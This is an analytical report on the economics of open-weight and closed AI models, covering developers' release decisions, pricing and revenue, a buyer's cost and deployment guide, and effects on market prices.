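Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, models this choice for a company that owns a share m of all the software products in which a language model is useful. Each product earns

profit = e^(−γx) · (qk)^α − k − P

where q is the language model's quality, k is the computing power spent on using it and P is the licence fee, which is zero for an open model. Products with a higher x are less suited to language models. Using a model also improves it. A closed model's quality rises each period by ψK, where K is the computing power its owner spends on using it. An open model's quality rises by ψK + φK′, where K′ is what everyone else spends. By publishing, the company gives up licence fees but gets a better model sooner for its own products.

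Habibi finds that a company releases its model openly only while its lead over the best existing open model is modest. Beyond a certain lead, licence fees are worth more than the benefits of releasing it. Companies that are neither small nor dominant are the most willing to release, because a small company has few products that would benefit and a dominant one gains little from outsiders' work. A company with a large lead also profits if the open community slows down, which gives it a motive to lobby for restrictions.

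Past releases fit the prediction that developers are less likely to publish a model when it has a larger lead. The chance that a developer would publish a new model fell by 10 to 11 percentage points for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on a 100-point benchmark. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers.

The evidence that outsiders' work benefits the developer is weaker. After Meta released LLaMA, language-model researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. But the increase in public contributions came mainly from academics, and Meta gains only from work it can see and use. A company that trains an open model further on its own data can keep the result private, so Habibi's assumption that all outside use improves the model overstates the benefit.

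*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for what customers learn. A business that builds a product on one model learns how to adapt it, which discourages it from switching. But greater openness makes it easier to adapt a rival's model too. If experience matters little, the developer does best by opening fully and charging a high fee before the customer leaves. If it matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to get the customer started and can then be more open again. A company can therefore become less open and later more open without any change in its goals.

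### Selling chips and cloud computing

Nvidia gains from open models whoever makes them, because it sells the processors that many hosts and private users need. It publishes its own Nemotron models, but they don't have to be the best for Nvidia to profit from open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of both open-weight and closed models grew after R1 came out and that demand for computing did not fall. The study adds that Chinese chip makers could threaten Nvidia's income by increasing competition if they reach sufficient scale and performance.

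Amazon's Ergo serves a similar purpose. Amazon designs its own Trainium processors and rents out models through its Bedrock service. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo produces over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 and 2,200 on a new system that adds a second type of processor. Amazon's Peter DeSantis said Ergo costs a fraction of what similar models do and that this was not a promotional price. When a customer chooses Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon sells time on its own chips and pays no outside developer for the model.

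Customers can run Ergo elsewhere, but Amazon optimised it for its own hardware. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy the model would initially be to run on other systems. Large hosts also need Amazon's agreement to undercut Bedrock, because the licence has a revenue limit.

Amazon has much less reason to use Ergo against the closed leaders. It invested $8 billion in Anthropic, a stake whose reported value Grogan gives as $60.6 billion in February 2026, and it sells Claude on Bedrock. In the example's terms, part of rM is negative for Amazon, because it loses as a shareholder when Anthropic's margin falls. Amazon presents Ergo as a complement to Claude for jobs where time and cost matter most, and as an American model for companies that want to keep their prompts and data private.

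### Selling the developer's own hosted version

DeepSeek mainly sells access to models that anyone else may also sell. It took in about 475 million yuan ($70 million) in the first seven months of 2026 and lost 715 million yuan, according to figures from The Information cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* (2026). Its gross margin on API sales, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 82.9%. If that is right, DeepSeek charged almost six times its direct costs, so competition from other companies hosting its models had not driven its price down to cost. This may be because DeepSeek runs its models more cheaply than outsiders can. Its overall gross margin was only 44.6%, perhaps because it gives its chatbot away.

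DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* (刘, 2026) lists the old and new rates for V4 Pro in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text the system processed in an earlier request.

| | Old price | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Other input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

Running a programming agent on DeepSeek's models now costs about four times as much at peak hours and twice as much at other times, for a task that reads 180,000 cached tokens and 20,000 new ones and writes 10,000. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* points out that DeepSeek had said in May it would make its earlier discount permanent. Mozilla describes the increase as the first rise in an open model's list price.

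DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, and a company short of computing power would likely charge more at peak times. While chips are scarce, other hosts can't easily take over all its customers, even with the same weights. The price increase therefore doesn't prove that an open developer could keep its prices up if hosts had plenty of spare machines.

DeepSeek's sales don't yet pay for its research. The hedge fund that founded it, High-Flyer, paid for the first three years from its own profits. DeepSeek then raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, including $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to AI Central's *The Dark Horse Goes Public* (2026). It reportedly raised another $15 billion in October, nearly twice the initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). At the rate DeepSeek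 lost money from January to July, the June funding alone would last about 40 years, so investors are evidently paying for a far larger company with much more computing power.

Moonshot loses fewer sales by selling each model before publishing its weights. Kimi K3 came out in July and was at first available only through Moonshot's own app and API, which turned interest into customers, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had already risen from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, mostly before K3 came out. The company sells chatbot subscriptions as well as access for businesses, and a subscriber who wants a finished product gets little from the weights alone.

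Moonshot is also trying to earn money when other companies host its models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing the revenue from hosting Kimi. Such agreements would bring in money from hosts that would otherwise pay Moonshot nothing. The French developer Mistral has long published some models while selling closed ones, along with help installing models on customers' own systems.

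### Rivals' margins, developers and recruits

It is hard to prove that a company publishes a model in order to damage a rival. American labs cut some prices in August 2026. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which the Chinese state-run Global Times attributes to pressure from Chinese developers in *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*. But Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at about the level of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* concludes that K3 revealed another credible supplier at an existing price, not a cheaper technology. A company mainly trying to destroy its rivals' margins would presumably have charged less.

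Alibaba's behaviour fits the motive better, but its apparent target was another open developer. Before Moonshot had published K3's weights, Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen3.8 at a tenth of the normal price and promised to publish that model too. The Decoder suspects that Alibaba wanted to disrupt Moonshot's momentum. Alibaba is also one of Moonshot's investors.

Open release attracts developers. By August 2026, outsiders had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Hugging Face count cited by Xu and colleagues. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that people who run small Qwen models locally also need cloud computing for their finished products. But downloading a model is free and doesn't tie anyone to Alibaba's cloud, so the number of derived models doesn't show how many developers become customers.

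In remarks quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Meta gave another reason for wanting developers to use its models. It said that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier to build new inventions into Meta's own products. Meta gets this benefit only if outsiders keep building for its models in particular.

Publishing good work also attracts researchers to a laboratory, but it doesn't keep them there. DeepSeek has recently lost important staff to ByteDance, Xiaomi and Tencent. AI Central reports that Liang told investors that to hold the team together, he needed to be able to offer the kind of pay that a listed company can.

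### Public money

Chinese public money reaches open developers partly through investment. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund took part in DeepSeek's first funding round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* (2026). State-owned China Mobile has invested in Moonshot. These investments help the companies survive but don't by themselves oblige them to publish anything. A government that likes open release because it spreads Chinese technology abroad could change its mind if it came to see the models as military assets.

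Public projects set up to publish their models are a more dependable source of open releases, but their models are much weaker. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla mentions trained its model, Apertus, on public supercomputers. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus was far behind the frontier. A public budget could evidently cover one large training run, but matching Moonshot would also have taken a more efficient design, far more reinforcement learning and the staff to do both.

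Ai2, the non-profit behind OLMo, is funded by philanthropy and grants. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million for open scientific models, about half from each. DeepSeek's reported October funding round was roughly a hundred times that amount. Grants of this size can keep fully open-source models available for research, but they can't replace the commercial releases that stay within a few months of the frontier.

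### How Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI changed course

Meta released its Llama models openly when it had little to lose by doing so. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2023 that he didn't expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term and wanted to build the technology into Meta's products. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, available only through its own apps and API. By then Zuckerberg wanted to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Llama had fallen behind, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

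Meta then returned to releasing open models but kept its strongest ones closed. It published a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August. On 12 October it announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and three days later it published Muse Spark Open. Meta built the open model from the older Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Zuckerberg publicly argues that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI. Meta also gave up little by releasing the model when it did, since Wonder had just replaced Muse Spark as the product to sell, and three Chinese open models already scored higher on one common programming test (The Indian Express).

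Alibaba has kept most of its largest models closed since 2024. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates Alibaba's move away from openness to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and points to three closed releases within three days the following spring, but earlier Max models had also been closed. The exception was Qwen3.8, whose weights Alibaba published on 13 August 2026, about two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's. According to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, it was the first Max-sized model that Alibaba had opened. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and again withheld the weights.

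Alibaba owns a large cloud business, and a closed model can also help it sell cloud computing, because customers can't run the model on another company's machines. Alibaba may therefore have less reason to publish than the simple example might suggest. It aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and exclusive models may serve that goal better than open ones. It doesn't seem to have closed Qwen4-Max to charge more. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives an input price of $1.50 per million tokens, while Alibaba charged overseas customers $2 for the open Qwen3.8.

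OpenAI has changed the least. It has kept its flagship models closed throughout and released its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss versions that check text against a written safety policy. These open models can attract customers who must run AI on their own machines, while taking few sales from the flagships.

### Will the releases stop?

Sceptics predict that companies will stop releasing open models once the models cost too much or sell too well. Meta's and Alibaba's behaviour largely supports the prediction about sales. Both companies readily release models that are small, old or useful against a competitor, but both have withheld their newest flagship.

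In November, Moonshot, a small company without a cloud business, published the strongest open-weight model available. This is the best counterexample to Habibi's account, under which both Moonshot's size and its lead over other open models should have led it to keep the model closed. A likely explanation is that publishing the weights loses Moonshot fewer sales than it seems to. Many Western companies won't send confidential data to a Chinese developer's servers, but they may run Kimi themselves or buy it from a host in their own country. Moonshot therefore loses little of their business by publishing the weights, and could gain some through revenue-sharing agreements.

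High costs haven't stopped the releases, because investors have been willing to fund them. That could change when the companies list on stock exchanges. Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open models. He owns about 78% of the company and the June investors received no votes, so they can't easily overrule him. But founder control doesn't guarantee that open releases will continue. Zuckerberg also controls Meta, which changed course twice in 2026.

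The new American entrants make it unlikely that open releases will stop completely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also cites evidence that the number of companies making open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones. But having many developers doesn't guarantee a strong model. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open model in early December would probably have been Ergo, almost six months behind the frontier instead of three. Useful open models therefore look fairly likely to keep appearing, but the supply of models close to the frontier depends on a handful of Chinese companies.

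### Financial signs to watch

The easiest sign to follow is the delay between selling a model and publishing it, which was 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot's delay grew to several months while its revenue rose, that would suggest its models had begun to sell too well to give away. A shorter delay, or signed revenue-sharing agreements with the large clouds, would suggest that publishing still pays.

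Moonshot has filed confidentially for a share listing in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek plans to file for one around the end of 2026. Their prospectuses should give better figures than the leaks available so far on how much they earn from hosted models and spend on research. If DeepSeek's API margin stays high after other hosts get more chips, that would show a developer can publish its weights and still profit from selling access, but if the margin collapses, open models will depend on companies that make money from other products or services.

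A company that finds training worthwhile but publishing unprofitable will launch its next model closed, as Alibaba did. If rising costs make training unaffordable, the company will instead delay or shrink its next model, and its research spending will fall along with its releases. For Amazon, the test is whether it pays for a successor to Ergo, and whether Trainium and Bedrock earn enough from the first model to justify one.

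## Choosing an open or a closed model for a given job

A business that needs a model today can look for the one that does its work well enough for the least money, without considering the developers' finances. It should first rule out models that can't meet strict legal requirements. For example, if patient records may not leave a hospital's network, the hospital needn't test a model that it can't run there. The business should then define what counts as a finished task, try several models on real examples, and calculate what each finished task costs. For the models that do well, it should also check control, privacy, licence terms and support.

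### Testing models on real work

For a programming agent, success might mean that the change passes the project's tests and a reviewer accepts it without edits. For a support assistant, it might mean that the customer doesn't come back with the same problem within a week. It is best to set the definition of success and the longest acceptable wait before seeing any results, so that nobody adjusts them to favour a particular model. Many jobs don't need the strongest model, as Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, argued in Fortune (2026), though Amazon also rents out the machines on which many customers run open models.

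Test examples should come from the business's own records and include awkward cases. Amazon's announcement of Ergo mentions only English, German and Spanish, so Business Today advises teams that work in Indian languages to test it first. Long documents need a separate test. In a comparison that Mozilla cites, models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%, although the two are much closer on many shorter tasks.

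A few dozen examples are enough to rule out a bad model but not to tell two good ones apart. If a model solves 65 of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about nine points either way. To be reasonably sure that a gap the size of Ergo's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's AI SWE test (65.4 to 58.6) is real, a buyer would need almost 400 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same tasks.

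### Why the price per token misleads

Two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. A model priced at $3 per million output tokens that writes 100,000 of them costs 30 cents, while one priced at $6 that writes 40,000 costs 24 cents. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore lists output tokens per task and cost per task separately from token prices.

Agents make the price list even less informative because they normally send the whole record of their work back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps and sends an average of 60,000 tokens per step, or 3.6 million in total. At Ergo's standard input price of $1 per million, that costs $3.60. But Amazon charges 3 cents per million for cached input, which the system has already processed. If 95% of the tokens are cached, the input costs 28 cents.

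Amazon's measured averages, which already include these effects, are $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task for Ergo and $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo saves only 17 cents per task, but the difference in time could matter more. Kimi's extra 7.4 minutes cost $7.40 if a programmer who costs $60 an hour has to wait for the result, but nothing if the agent works overnight.

A model's speed in tokens per second can mislead in the same way, because a fast model may write a lot before it finishes. Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock* compares 83 models on Amazon's service by how long they take to complete a task. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model, took 2.3 minutes, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 took 2.5 and 3.3 minutes at their low-effort settings. Buyers should therefore test a strong closed model at low effort before assuming they need a different model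 to save time.

### Adding the cost of failures

Suppose each attempt costs r to run and c to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the business repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost per finished task = (r + c) / p

Mint describes Amazon's cost figures as averages for AI software engineering tasks, which suggests they come from AI SWE. The table treats the AI SWE scores as success rates and combines them with these costs. Amazon published no cost for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85.3, so the last column gives the most that one Opus run could cost before Ergo became the cheaper choice.

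| Cost of checking an attempt | Ergo, per finished task | Kimi K3.1 Pro, per finished task | Break-even cost of one Opus 5.5 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.16 | $2.70 | $1.84 |
| $5 | $9.80 | $11.23 | $3.36 |
| $20 | $32.74 | $36.83 | $7.92 |

If automatic tests check the work for almost nothing, Opus is worth 30% more per run than Ergo. If each check takes 15 minutes of a programmer's time at $80 an hour, Opus is worth more than five times as much per run as Ergo. Expensive checking therefore favours the more accurate model, which at present is usually a closed one.

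The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If a person finishes the failed tasks instead, at a cost of F each, the average cost is r + c + (1 − p)F. With $20 for checking and $150 for a person's work, Ergo averages $73 per task and Opus averages $50, even though Opus costs $7.92 a run. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it doesn't, the business has to add the expected cost of mistakes that reach customers, which may exceed all the other costs combined.

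### What it costs to run a model oneself

A company that rents or buys machines pays for them whether or not they are busy. Its cost is

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

where utilisation is the share of the machine's capacity that the company really uses. Take an illustrative machine that costs $48 an hour and can generate 10,000 tokens a second. It would reach that total only by answering many requests together, because each time it reads a weight from memory it can then use it for all of them. At full use it generates 36 million tokens an hour, at $1.33 per million. At 20% use the cost is $6.67, and it matches Ergo's hosted output price of $3 at about 44%.

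Few companies can keep a machine busy 44% of the time with office work alone. Nine hours a day, five days a week, is only 27% of the week, so even a machine that is fully busy during those hours costs about $5 per million tokens. The company could run non-urgent work at night, or rent the machine by the hour and switch it off outside office hours. A host can reach 44% more easily because its customers are busy at different hours.

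An engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds about $23 for every hour the machine is available, which raises the break-even point to 66%. Input tokens add to the hosted price, but they also reduce a self-hosted machine's output because it spends time processing them. If each million output tokens comes with ten million input tokens, nine million of them cached, the hosted price of the bundle is $4.27. If processing that input cuts the machine's output by a quarter, self-hosting breaks even at 61%, with the engineer included.

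A quicker check is to compare monthly bills. The machine in the example costs about $35,000 a month, or $52,000 with the engineer, so self-hosting can't save money for a company that pays a host less than that. Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of the host Fireworks, gave a similar range for when to adapt a cheaper model. He told a conference in Helsinki that a new product with 10,000 to 100,000 users may spend $10,000 to $100,000 a month on AI, and that adapting a cheaper model is worthwhile at that point, according to Inc. Russia. Fireworks sells this service, so the range is best treated as a reason to do the calculation.

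### Hardware for models of different sizes

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is roughly the total number of weights, active or not, times the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing, and more for long documents and many simultaneous users.

| Total weights | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits | Typical hardware |
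|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | A good laptop, at 4 bits |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 64 GB | A 24 GB graphics card, at 4 bits |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor at 4 bits, at least two at 16 |
| 1.1 trillion (Ergo) | 550 GB | 2,200 GB | Four Nvidia GB300 processors at 4 bits, 16 processors at 16 |

Ergo's four-bit version is larger in practice, at 626 GB, because some of its weights are stored at more than four bits. An eight-bit version needs eight Nvidia Blackwell processors. Mint takes its requirements for Ergo from the guide to SGLang, a program for running models, and they are the minimum for loading and using the model. A company with hundreds of users may need several such machines, plus a spare in case one fails.

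Models that fit on smaller hardware are weaker. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fitted on one processor scored far below the leader. A company should therefore test the model it can afford to run, at the precision it plans to use.

### Control, privacy and licences

A company that holds a model's weights can train the model further on its own data and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility", according to Uren (2026). A fixed version is valuable when a company has spent months validating a system, because the model's developer can't change it. But the company must find and fix the model's faults itself, or move to a newer model and repeat the validation.

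Closed models carry a further risk of interruption. Sherwood News reports that the US government, citing national security, took action against Anthropic within about a week of Claude Fable 5's public release. A customer that depends on one closed model should test a replacement before it needs one. Open models also carry political risk. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, which jointly investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions could cut companies off from new versions, but they could keep running the weights they already had.

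Privacy depends mainly on who runs the machine. Amazon promotes Ergo as a way for companies to keep their prompts and data private, but a customer who uses it through a host still sends both to the host. In the autumn of 2026, the host Fireworks disclosed two security breaches in which attackers reached the data of customers including Notion and Uber.

For data protection, the terms of service may matter more than whether the weights are open. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Bedrock doesn't store prompts or outputs from Ergo or train on them. Requests from India may still go to data centres abroad, which could rule the service out for some sensitive work. According to Mozilla, closed developers usually include independent security audits, terms for American health data and an option to retain no data. A company that runs its own model has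 to arrange its own security and may need to prove it to auditors. A small firm without security staff could easily end up with weaker data protection than a large provider would offer.

The model itself can also be a security risk. Independent researchers cited by the committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Uren calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have faults that ordinary tests miss. That is true of closed models too, but a company can test for this particular fault by running the same coding tasks with and without such subjects in the prompt.

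DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and compares a cryptographic fingerprint of each file with the expected one. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since its publication. It can't reveal unwanted behaviour that the developer trained into the model, so the company still needs to limit what the model can do.

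The last things to check are the licence and the model's origin. A company that resells model access may need the developer's permission, as Ergo's licence shows, and one that sells to the US government should also check the origin. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. The Trump administration is separately considering whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Neither measure is law, but a company that expects to bid for federal work has reason to avoid building a product around a model it might have to remove.

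### Why open models reach production less often

In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, including half who used both. But open models reached production, meaning a live product or service, less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

Mozilla thinks open models are held back by deployment tools rather than by the models' ability. It found that developers at larger companies put closed models into production more often than those at small companies, but found no such difference for open models. If money were the obstacle, large companies should have overcome it. The finding gives Mozilla's explanation some support, but open models are free to download, so developers may simply start more casual experiments with them that they never meant to turn into products.

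The survey also asked 1,411 developers about their main difficulties:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

Mozilla reports that developers who had abandoned open models named operational problems more often than those who still used them. Both groups mentioned cost, the most common concern, and compliance about equally often, so cost doesn't explain why some developers gave up. A company considering an open model should therefore decide who will update it, monitor it for failures and respond to outages at night. Buying access from a hosting provider removes much of that work, and the company can still move the same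 weights elsewhere.

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere chose

The House committees examined three companies in detail, all of which said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. Their choices show which jobs they give to open models, but not how common the use of Chinese models is, because the committees picked the companies as examples of that use.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' machines. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that each day an assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts, and another model, fine-tuned for the task, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Cutting the cost of each summary by one cent would save $2,500 a day. The tasks are also repetitive, which makes it easier to train a model for them and measure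 the result.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese companies had no access to Airbnb's data. This is plausible, since the Qwen model it uses runs on American machines and Airbnb isn't Alibaba's customer. Airbnb also said in November that the great majority of its AI use relied on American models, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況* (2026).

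DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take up to six months. Because the spending threshold is low, the count of 25 is a poor measure of how much DoorDash depends on these models. The six-month figure is more useful because it is a rough upper limit on how long DoorDash would need to replace any one of them.

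DoorDash's automatic code reviewer sends simpler work to an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and harder work to a closed one, Claude Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery reports that in DoorDash's own test, this pair did better and cost less than the previous pair of closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using Kimi, because Fable 5 was also newer than the models it replaced.

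Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to train a base model from scratch. The public learned of Composer's origin only after an independent developer identified it, so buyers who care where a model comes from need to ask vendors which base model they used. Cursor has since told the committees that it is considering moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models and may also have commercial reasons for the change.

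The three cases count against security expert Mark Montgomery's claim, quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), that companies will always ignore safety to save money. Airbnb kept its data with American providers, and DoorDash set up several safeguards. But the companies themselves provided these accounts, and neither account shows that the safeguards would stop a determined attack.

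### Which kind suits which job

A closed model is usually the better choice when tasks are hard, few in number and expensive to check. A law firm that reviews 50 complex contracts a month would save little on model fees by using an open model, and a missed clause could lose it a client. In Mozilla's figures from September, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work that uses chess-style ratings, which means judges would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. A start-up with no one to maintain servers also has good reason to begin with a closed model, at least until its monthly bill is large enough to justify a change.

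An open model run on an organization's own machines suits a factory without a reliable internet connection or a hospital whose records must stay on site. It also suits a research group that needs to repeat an experiment with the same model years later. These users may reasonably pay more per token than a host would charge. If the only aim is to save money, the work must be steady enough to keep the machines busy.

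An open model run by a hosting provider is often the best starting point for a large volume of routine work, such as sorting documents or summarising calls. A company avoids the fixed cost of machines, can train the model for its own task, and can move the model onto its own hardware later if its hosting bill grows.

A mix works well when a business can check results cheaply. Suppose that an open model costs 50 cents per attempt and solves 70% of tasks, and that a closed model costs $5 and solves all of them. Trying the open model first and passing on its failures costs 0.50 + 0.3 × 5 = $2 per task, less than half the cost of always using the closed model. With a checking cost of c for every attempt, trying the cheap model first saves money only if

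r(cheap) + c < p(cheap) × (r(strong) + c)

In this example, trying the open model first is cheaper only if c, the cost of each check, is below $10. If a person spends $20 worth of time on each check, trying the open model first costs $28 per task, compared with $25 for going straight to the closed model.

The alternative is to judge a task's difficulty in advance, as DoorDash does, and send it to just one model. This avoids paying for failed first attempts, but the weaker model may give a plausible wrong answer if it receives a hard task. Amazon now offers automatic routing on Bedrock, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026). A company using such a service can send a random sample of the tasks judged easy to both models and compare the answers to see how often the router picks a model that can't do the task.

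## What open models do to prices, market power and access

A customer who buys an open-weight model from one host can usually switch to another that sells the same weights, so hosts compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. If an efficient host spends $1 to generate a million tokens and the going price is $3, a second host can win customers by charging $2.50 and a third by charging $2. This can continue until the price barely covers machines, electricity and staff.

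Cheap hosting also limits what a closed developer can charge for a model of the same quality, but the developer can still charge extra for a better one. If a customer loses F each time a model fails at a task, the most it should pay for one attempt by the closed model is

price of open model + (closed success rate − open success rate) × F

Suppose an open model costs 50 cents per attempt and solves 70% of tasks, while a closed one solves 80%. A customer who loses $20 on each failure should pay up to $2.50 per attempt for the closed model, but one who loses only $1 should pay no more than 60 cents. If a new open model then solves 80% of tasks for 50 cents per attempt, neither customer should pay more than that for the closed one.

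### How far hosts push prices down

More than 40 providers sell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports prices of about one cent per million input tokens and 65 cents per million output tokens. It attributes these low prices to both competition among the providers and heavy caching.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, offers another explanation for cheap Chinese models. It writes that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. Subsidies may well help pay for training, but independent hosts have to cover their own running costs, so a model that many of them sell cheaply is probably cheap to run.

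Prices don't always fall to cost. A host whose machines are already at capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, and computing power was scarce in 2026. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. This scarcity may partly explain DeepSeek's high margin on API sales.

Licences can also weaken competition. The committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they see this as the start of a phase in which developers make money from customers who have come to depend on them. If a developer took a fifth of each host's revenue, a host with costs of $1 would have to charge at least $1.25 to break even. But a developer can't easily impose such terms on a model it has already released under a permissive licence, so customers could keep buying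 the old version at the old price.

### Prices at different levels of quality

If hosts hold prices down and closed developers charge for extra quality, open models should offer the best value for most work, and closed models should lead only where the highest quality is needed. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by its lowest available price, then looked for models that no other model beat on both cost and score. In November 2025, open models made up much of the low-cost and mid-cost part of this group, while closed models more often had the lowest error rates.

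The result covers only one test and is now dated. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro later nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science. Closed models have a clearer advantage on newer and harder tests, so the part of the market where their developers can charge a premium shifts as open models improve.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast prices fall at a fixed level of quality. They fitted the equation

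log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where logit(score) is the log-odds of the score and t is time. A negative β₂ means that the same score gets cheaper every year. For models on the frontier, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. It fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The researchers compared the prices of closed and open models to separate the effects of competition and technical progress. They assumed that hosts charge little more than it costs to run an open model. Under that assumption, if closed prices fell eightfold in a year and open prices sixfold, shrinking margins would account for the remaining factor of 1.3. Closed prices did fall slightly faster. They also dropped suddenly for models scoring from 40% to 60%, while open prices did not, which suggests that closed developers were cutting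 their margins. Better methods still contributed more to falling prices than competition did. This split is uncertain because DeepSeek's high API margin shows that open models can carry a large mark-up.

Although any given level of quality was getting cheaper, the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and generated more text before answering. A buyer who always wants the best model could therefore see its bills rise.

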